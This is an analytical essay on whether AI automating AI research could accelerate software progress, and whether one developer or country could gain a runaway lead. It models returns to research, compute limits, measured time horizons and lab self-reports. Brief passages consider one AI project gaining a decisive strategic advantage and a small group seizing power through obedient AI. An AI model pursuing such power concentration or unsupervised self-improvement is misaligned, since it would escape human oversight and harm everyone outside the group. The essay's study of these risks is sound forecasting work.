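An AI company can improve its models by using more computing power, or compute, or by getting more out of the same compute with better software. Software here means training methods, model designs and code. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level. For example, training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, was about 700 times faster in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of roughly 2.5 times a year.

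The feedback loop starts when researchers at an AI company find a way to train or run models with less compute. The company can then train a more capable model on the same chips, or run more copies of the one it has. If those models do research, they add to the company's research effort and may help it find the next improvement sooner.

Part of the gain can be lost at each step. Cheaper training might make the next model only slightly better, and a better model might speed up research only slightly. Later improvements may also be harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop.

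Suppose software efficiency is 100 and rises by 10 a year, a growth rate of 10%. If efficiency reaches 200 and then rises by 20 a year, the growth rate is still 10%. The growth rate rises only if the yearly gain more than doubles when efficiency doubles. If the yearly gain increases but less than doubles, the growth rate falls.

### Why *r* = 1 is the dividing line

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts this into an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In slightly different notation, the equation is

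growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*ᵖ / *A*ᵇ

where *A* is software efficiency, *E* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *b* measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. The exponent *p* measures how much extra researchers add when they all work at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The returns to research, *r*, are *p* divided by *b*.

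Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so *E* rises in step with *A*. The equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *k*′ × *A*ᵖ⁻ᵇ

where *k*′ is another constant. If *p* is larger than *b*, *r* is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *p* is smaller than *b*, *r* is below 1 and the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

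A numerical example gives the same result. Suppose *p* is 1, a company has done 100 units of research so far, its AI does 10 units a year, and the company switches to better AI researchers only when efficiency has doubled. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research doubles efficiency, so the first doubling needs another 100 units and takes ten years. The AI then does 20 units a year, but the next doubling needs 200 units, so it also takes ten years.

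If *r* is 2, doubling the total research doubles efficiency twice. The first efficiency doubling takes 41 units of research and about four years, and the second takes 59 units and about three years. If *r* is 0.5, the first efficiency doubling takes 300 units and 30 years, and the second takes 1,200 units and 60 years.

The table assumes that AI improves itself continuously and that the first doubling takes a year.

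| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4.4 years | 360 years | over 500,000 years |
| 0.83 | 14 months | 21 months | 43 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days |

Progress slows over time if *r* is 0.83 and accelerates if *r* is 1.2, but the two would be hard to tell apart at first. The first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take about 6.8 years at 0.83 and 4 years at 1.2. With *r* at 1.2, the formula reaches infinite efficiency after about nine years, so something outside the formula would have to end the process earlier. If *p* is below 1, both the acceleration and the slowdown are more gradual, but progress still accelerates only when *r* is above 1.

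### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, is the best-known study of the subject. It found that research effort had risen while research productivity had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. Its figures for the whole American economy give an *r* of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gives 0.25. If AI took over all research in such an economy, with a fixed stock of chips and no other change, growth would fade quickly.

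But ideas can get harder to find even when *r* is above 1. Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took over 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so *r* for this technology was about 5. The industry needed ever more researchers because chips could not do the research themselves. If they could have, progress in chips would have accelerated.

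*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives another reason why rising effort doesn't have to slow progress. Each improvement can take more work than the last and still arrive sooner, if more contributors work in parallel or if shared methods save them from repeating others' work. Writing, printing and digital networks all had this effect.

Software is closer to the work that AI would automate, but good data on it are rare. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play as much. It measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the plausible range, about 0.5 to 1.1, includes both fading and accelerating progress.

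Epoch AI also estimated *r* for computer vision, for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and for two kinds of program that solve mathematical and logical problems. All four central estimates were above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Each estimate was based on the field's average rate of improvement and the number of authors publishing on the subject. The model requires the cost of running AI researchers, but the computer vision estimate uses the cost of training, and the reinforcement learning estimate uses the amount of practice a system needs. Epoch AI trusts the chess estimate most and does not consider the evidence strong support for acceleration from software alone.

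Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more inclined to expect it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback from fully automated research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a later report with Thomas Houlden, Davidson used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. That range includes most of the futures in the table.

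Newer work has moved the estimates in both directions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses used figures for software progress that were too low, and that correcting them makes acceleration more likely. It also argues that much of this progress may have come from better training data and from a few techniques that work best at very large scale. Those techniques are of little use to a company that cannot get more chips.

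### What if research needs more chips as well as more researchers?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, they would have to wait for compute to test their ideas.

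How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can replace chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When it is high, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully. When it is zero, research needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without more chips. The table shows how total research effort changes if a company gets 100 times as many researchers with the same chips, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

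| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort rises |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | not at all |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on how leading AI companies divided their resources as the prices of researchers and compute changed. They got about 2.6 with a model that counts total research compute. Their estimate fell to about zero when the model accounted for experiments on the newest models becoming more expensive as those models grow. They could not tell from the data which version was right, so both ends of the table remain possible.

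Whether AI progress speeds up further progress depends on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company with the same chips can run more of them. This eases the shortage of compute as AI improves, but more efficient small experiments help much less if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the newest models.

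Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that allowing for compute cuts estimates of *r* to about a third of their previous size, which brings them below 1. Before that adjustment, much of the probability in estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lay above 1. A cut of about that size makes sense because companies added chips and researchers at the same time, so leaving chips out of the estimate attributes all the progress to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that salaries made up roughly a third of the cost of training models. If researchers account for a third of the progress, then adding AI researchers alone has a third of the effect that estimates without compute imply.

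This correction also rests on little data. Ho and Whitfill argue that existing figures are not enough to answer the question and that companies should run experiments. For example, companies could randomly assign some teams more researchers and others more compute, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

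Compute could also hold back the loop because some software improvements pay off only on bigger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that software for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, had improved by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula for capability:

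capability = the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*

Here *A* is the software level and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. They point out that companies may have looked for methods suited to large scale because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found other methods.

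World AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which creates a second, slower feedback loop. But companies have financed most of their spending from investors rather than revenue, and in the first three months of 2026 local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects. The compute objection therefore applies most strongly to the idea that software progress could accelerate without more computing power.

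### Speeding up the easy parts

AI may also automate some kinds of research much sooner than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours. If AI makes one of them ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 55, and making that process instant would only reduce it to 50. Progress speeds up while AI is improving one process, then stalls because AI cannot improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

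Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent, a system that works through a task by itself, to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. On this view, many AI discoveries in one month are weak evidence that the next month will bring as many, since the agent may have already found most of what it can reach. A better agent can reach higher, but self-improvement would continue only if each new model brought enough new discoveries within reach to make up for those already made.

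METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors had cut the training time 33-fold in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of a person's time for each further 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

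METR then gave six AI models the 78th record, from March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it. At the estimated cost, $10,000 would pay a person to find about four such 1% gains. The models made only small contributions. But people had already optimised this program heavily, so the experiment tested whether AI could find the hard improvements that remained. Models may do better on code that few people have tried to improve.

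An acceleration could also stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Computers can immediately check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise on many such tasks. Few jobs offer such quick feedback. Software efficiency might therefore accelerate while AI's usefulness to a factory or an army grows at its previous pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything at once, though a narrow system might discover a method that improves AI in general.

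### What the measurements show so far

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In the January 2026 edition, *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If these trends are right, the horizon has grown superexponentially.

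Later figures weaken that conclusion. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months. If the later value were 20% lower and the earlier one unchanged, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since estimated 4.2 months, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), for a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months.

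The horizon therefore doubles much faster than it did before 2023, but there is no clear evidence that the doubling time is still shrinking. METR can't currently check, because it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. In spring 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so its tests became imprecise just as AI began to do a large share of research.

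A longer horizon is also an imperfect sign of faster research. A system that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the horizon must shoot up at some point if AI approaches that level, even if underlying progress stays steady.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI calculated that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. From September 2024 to September 2026, it rose 14 points a year. Between August 2025 and September 2026, it rose from 150 (OpenAI's GPT-5) to 167 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year. Growth in the best score therefore sped up once and has since been fairly steady, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it keep speeding up.

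The index's units are arbitrary, so a straight line on it need not mean exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each point is the same percentage gain in capability, which makes a steady rise in points exponential growth. On that scale, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and software efficiency has grown about threefold a year by a common estimate. Together they multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than it has. Steady growth in money, chips and staff is therefore enough to explain the index's recent rise, without any added speedup from AI doing research. This is only a rough check, because the 6.5 comes from the same index and nobody outside the companies knows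 how much compute the newest models used.

### What the laboratories say about their own research

Most evidence that AI is changing research comes from the companies that sell AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* puts the share below 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2025. Lines of code adopted per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But AI can write more lines than a task needs, and code is an intermediate product, so an eightfold rise in code does not mean an eightfold rise in discoveries.

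Anthropic also compared AI and human decisions about what research step to take next. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 64% of the time in April 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Handing a quarter of a company's research to AI might not speed up improvements if the other three-quarters limits the pace.

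Anthropic's researchers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But in METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, and believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is a poor guide to today's productivity, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

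OpenAI's figures concern how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending rose from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August. It began to climb steeply in late July, which Willison guessed was when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth the money, but the chart measures spending rather than research output.

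### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these numbers into a test of whether AI progress can sustain itself. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. They estimate that total research effort has too, so they put the returns to research at 1. One unit of software progress, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, adds about 6.5 points to the Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

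They then estimate how much each point has added to engineers' productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers are now four times as productive, each of those points added about 9%. This is below the 15% threshold, so they conclude that the loop is not currently self-sustaining.

The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure very likely overstates the gain, and a twofold gain would give about 4% per point. Research effort also depends on more than productivity at engineering tasks. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, in line with the estimate for salaries, a fourfold productivity gain raises total effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

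The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast software has been improving. The table applies their formula to several estimates they list, assuming in each case that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in software | Returns to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13–14% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

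The last row comes from a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of building a model. The loop would already be strong enough if both that estimate and the fourfold productivity gain were right, but not if either is much too high. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, given how much compute OpenAI now devotes to AI coding, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold again.

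Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the gain per point is probably rising. An average over the past 18 months or so hides this trend. A loop that is too weak now could become strong enough with a later model, or a chip shortage could limit it first. In METR's note about the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

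Forecasters were divided even before the latest models appeared. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast and the study's can both be right, because an AI that builds its successor unaided speeds up progress only if the returns to research are high enough.

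## What do models predict for the lead of one AI developer or country?

If AI speeds up its own progress, followers may speed up too, so acceleration alone does not determine who pulls ahead. Three writers have tried to predict how the gap would change. Kokotajlo reasoned from the Industrial Revolution and later withdrew the central step of his argument. Tom Davidson asked whether one country's economy could outgrow all the others combined. Tobias Sytsma built a mathematical model of two rival blocs and ran it 4,000 times with different assumptions.

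### The Industrial Revolution, ten times faster

Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even though he accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He was answering people who often cited that forecast and thought it unrealistic that a single AI project could dominate the world. They expected steady progress across many projects, with trade and theft keeping everyone close together.

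Kokotajlo began by comparing military powers from different dates with Elo ratings, which predict the results of chess games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. He imagined Germany in 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910. The claim is plausible for a battle at sea or in the air, where a few modern ships or planes could destroy many old ones. It is less plausible for a long war, because Germany in 1939 depended on imported oil and iron ore and would be at war with the countries that supplied them.

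He argued from this comparison that leads of 0.3 to 3 years, which technology companies often have, could be decisive in a world moving 10 to 100 times faster. He thought such a lead could also grow, because a project can use everything that others publish as well as the discoveries it keeps to itself. The leading project would only need a larger private stock of ideas than any single rival, and would not have to invent more than the rest of the world combined.

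The argument holds only if leaks and spying speed up much less than research does. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb. He also expected investors to support a secretive project that earned nothing for several years, since DeepMind's parent company was then covering its losses of about a billion dollars a year.

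In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner's one-year lead shrinks to six months through spying, sales and leaks. He mistakenly equated those six months with 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years. The lead therefore reaches his 30-year threshold only if the speed-up is at least 60-fold.

A few months later he noticed a more serious mistake. He had confused ideas with clock time, which he corrected in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. His two identical cars stand for projects that keep all their ideas secret. Each discovery helps the leader make more discoveries, so its lead in ideas grows while its lead in years stays the same.

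The table uses invented numbers for a case in which the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. The follower starts 270 ideas behind and learns only from public research. Then all research speeds up tenfold.

| | Before the speed-up | After a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Public ideas per year | 90 | 900 |
| Leader's private ideas per year | 10 | 100 |
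| Leader's starting lead in ideas | 270 | 270 |
| The same lead in clock time | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Lead needed to dominate, according to Kokotajlo | 30 years | 3 years |
| The same requirement in ideas | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Time the leader needs to get there | 243 years | 24 years |

Even without any leak, the leader's three-year lead falls to less than four months, because the follower can now pick up 270 ideas from public research in that time. The leader would need to be 2,700 ideas ahead to regain a three-year lead. Kokotajlo thought this would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into 30 years during the twentieth century.

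In the table, the lead needed to dominate and the leader's actual lead shrink by the same factor in years, so in both columns the leader starts 270 ideas ahead and must get 2,700 ahead. The speed-up only lets it reach that lead sooner. The share of progress that the leader makes privately matters more than the speed-up. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to dominate. If the leader finds 300 ideas a year privately and takes 700 from public research, a three-year lead is 2,100 ideas, and the leader reaches it in about six years instead of 24.

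Real rivals would also make private discoveries and rediscover some of the leader's, which would lengthen these times. Self-improving AI would shorten them if the leader's private ideas made it faster at finding more. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in the past, but he no longer had the argument that had made one look easy to get.

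### Could one country outgrow all the others?

A country might also pull ahead just by growing faster, without hiding its ideas. Davidson explored this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he called speculative. He considers only the economics, not military intervention.

If AI and robots could do all work, an economy could turn extra output into extra workers much faster than it can today, and those workers would produce still more output. Davidson thinks growth would then probably accelerate, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. To show what acceleration would do, he assumes that each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, the hyperbolic pattern Kremer described for population. The table applies this to a country that starts with an output of 100 and annual growth of 5%, and another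 that starts with an output of 50 and annual growth of 2.5%.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Larger country's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 200 | 67 | 3 | 75% |
| 15 | 400 | 80 | 5 | 83% |
| 19 | 2,000 | 95 | 21 | 95% |
| 19.8 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 | 99% |

The ratio rises from 2 to 101, although both countries follow the same law of growth and the smaller one is always 20 years behind. Davidson estimates that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. Countries' output has recently doubled about every 30 years, but he thinks advanced technology could allow doubling times of weeks.

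The first obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world is trade, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

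He thinks the leading country in AI might pass that mark by itself. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar increase would put the United States at about 70%. He is presumably applying the increase to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since multiplying the American share of 25% by eight would give 200%. The ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, for a share of 73%. But Britain's rise is a weak precedent for a country producing most of the world's output, because Britain began from a tiny share and, by Maddison's estimates, peaked at about 9%.

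No country is self-sufficient either. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, knows. Davidson imagines that a country with more than half of world output suddenly stops trading, and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and it would soon recover if output was doubling every year or faster. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms of trade.

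This reply works only if every country loses the same share of its output. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output. If its output falls by two-thirds, while the other countries keep trading among themselves and lose only one-third of theirs, the leader's share drops to about 43%, and the others can outgrow it.

Davidson takes the diffusion objection most seriously, because followers can copy what the leader has to discover. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own on its answers, and foreign engineers can take apart a chip or a robot. To stop this, a government would have to block many of its own companies' most profitable sales, accepting a smaller economy now in return for a larger share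 of the world's output later.

Even if the leading country had the best AI, most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be elsewhere. American AI systems might tell German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, because both sides would gain. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. Davidson therefore tentatively expects the technology to spread widely, unless American companies buy up the foreign factories or instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy the technology.

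A coalition might also worry about setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth shut out the other 49 and outgrow them, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it had more than half of world output and made a coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He doubts that the United States would do this on its own, since its companies compete for foreign sales and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. He considers two other cases more likely: a group of allies extending today's controls on chip exports to keep AI from authoritarian states, or a small group seizing power and using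 obedient AI to run the government and economy.

A lead gained in this way could still be temporary, because followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. But Davidson points out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's energy and materials while it was ahead, and copying its technology later would not give followers those resources.

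He thinks a single company could also outgrow the rest of the world, though he considers it unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps after automating its own research and buying most of the world's computing power. Then it would need to gain more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital before a rival matched its AI. If it started with $1 trillion of capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion he says the rest of the world owns.

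Davidson himself estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. At that speed the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. He later added that the company would probably have AI well beyond AGI by then, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

### How a lead could feed itself without self-improving AI

Davidson's argument depends on growth accelerating. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) also looked for ways a gap could widen without AI improving itself. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policies.

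His model follows two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks three gaps between them, in the quality of their AI technology, in deployment (how widely their economies use it), and in hardware such as chips and data centres. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader is twice as far along, and 4.6 means it is 100 times as far along. The leader also gets a head start, an outside advantage lasting from three months to two years. Once the head start has faded, and as long as the leader has enough hardware, the equations in slightly different notation are

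yearly change in *x* = *λ*₁ × *x* + *β* × *z*

yearly change in *z* = *λ*₂ × *z* + *ρ* × *x*

yearly change in *h* = *λ*₃ × *h* + *μ* × *y*

where *x* is the technology gap, *z* the deployment gap, *h* the hardware gap and *y* the income gap. If investment responds quickly to productivity, *y* is the sum of *x* and *z*. The terms *β*, *ρ* and *μ* let one gap widen another. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology (*β*), better technology encourages wider use (*ρ*), and income pays for hardware (*μ*). When the leader lacks the hardware to use as much AI as it wants, another term slows the growth of *z*, and technology then learns from *h* instead.

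The most important number is *λ*₁, the technology feedback. The technology gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's. If *λ*₁ is negative, copying shrinks the gap, and a value of −0.14 halves it every five years. If *λ*₁ is positive, the leader uses its better AI to build still better AI, and the gap grows faster as it widens. At 0.5 the gap doubles every 1.4 years, which squares the ratio each time. A leader twice as good as its follower would be four times as good after 1.4 years, 16 times after 2.8 years and 256 times after 4.2 years.

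Sytsma's most interesting result is that the gaps can widen even when *λ*₁ is negative. If the leader has enough hardware, this happens when

*β* × *ρ* > *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

He calls this the development flywheel. Suppose *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both −0.2 and both gaps are 0.1, which means the leader is about 10% ahead on each. Copying removes 0.02 from each gap in a year. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.1, each gap adds only 0.01 to the other, so both shrink. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.3, each adds 0.03, so both grow. In the second case, the leader's technology gets further ahead because more people use it, even though followers keep copying and no AI does research on its successor.

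A flywheel soon needs more chips and electricity than the leader has. A slower loop can then take over, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves the technology, which raises income. If investment responds quickly, the gap grows when *β* × *μ* is greater than *λ*₁ × (*λ*₃ + *μ*). With *λ*₁ and *λ*₃ at −0.2, *β* at 0.9 and *μ* at 0.1, the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02, so the gap grows. A hardware shortage can therefore help the leader keep its lead if it can afford to relieve the shortage sooner than its rival.

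Sytsma assumes that copying removes the same percentage of the logarithmic gap each year, however far behind the follower is. He acknowledges that if that percentage rose as the gap widened, gaps would widen under fewer conditions, and those that did widen would settle at a very large but finite size. His assumption therefore rules out an advantage of backwardness strong enough to stop a runaway gap, which is the point on which the two kinds of catch-up model disagree.

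### What the 4,000 simulations found

Most of the model's parameters are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely. He ran 500 simulations of 20 years each for every combination of four head starts and two investment speeds. Across all 4,000 simulations, about 21% were converging, meaning the leader's advantage would fade. Another 28% were diverging but had not reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20, when the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

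The remaining 51% reached a hundredfold gap, about five times the ratio between the world's richest and poorest regions in 1998. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades.

The length of the head start hardly affected how many runs converged, but it did affect how severe the divergence became. With fast investment, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a two-year head start. Slow investment delayed the divergence but did not prevent it.

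Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had positive technology feedback. Of the other 82, the hardware loop produced 80 and the development flywheel alone produced two. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about ten years with positive feedback and 14.5 years without it.

Sytsma's finding that the gap diverges in most runs follows largely from the range he chose for *λ*₁. He drew values from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight were positive. Within his ranges, a positive value always makes the gap diverge, because no other term is strong enough to reverse it. At most about 38% of runs could therefore have converged.

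About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws were probably positive, and 1,942 of these (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) did. The table combines these two rates to estimate how often a hundredfold gap would occur with other proportions of positive draws.

| Share of draws with positive feedback | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
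| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5%, as in the RAND report | 51% |

The table assumes that positive values are still spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If they were mostly close to zero, fewer runs would reach a hundredfold gap within 20 years. So if positive feedback has only a 10% chance, the model implies that the probability of such a gap is roughly one in eight or lower.

Sytsma also gives little support for the upper limit of 0.5. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, which adds three times the current rate, and that half of software progress counts towards technology quality. He then guesses that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after others copy it. The result is 3 × 1.4 × ½ × ¼, or about 0.53, which he rounds down.

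Another problem is that the calculation estimates how much the logarithmic gap would grow in a year, whereas the model multiplies *λ*₁ by that gap. The two agree only when the logarithmic gap is 1, which means the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. At a hundredfold lead, the model makes the gap grow 4.6 times as fast as the calculation supports, and at leads smaller than 2.7 times it makes the gap grow too slowly.

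The sign of *λ*₁ should depend on the returns to research, *r*, and on the speed of copying. In Epoch AI's equation, a leader with better software grows faster than its follower if *r* is above 1 and more slowly if it is below 1. If AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed and nobody copies, the logarithmic gap changes each year by (*p* − *b*) times the growth rate of software, multiplied by the gap. With copying, *λ*₁ is roughly (*p* − *b*) times the growth rate of software, minus the share of the gap that copying removes each year. The table is based on a *p* of 1, software efficiency that triples every year, and copying that removes 15% of the logarithmic gap a year, the middle of Sytsma's range for negative feedback.

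| Returns to research (*r*) | Technology feedback without copying | Technology feedback with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (Epoch AI's chess estimate) | −0.23 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 1.2 (central value used by Davidson and Houlden) | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

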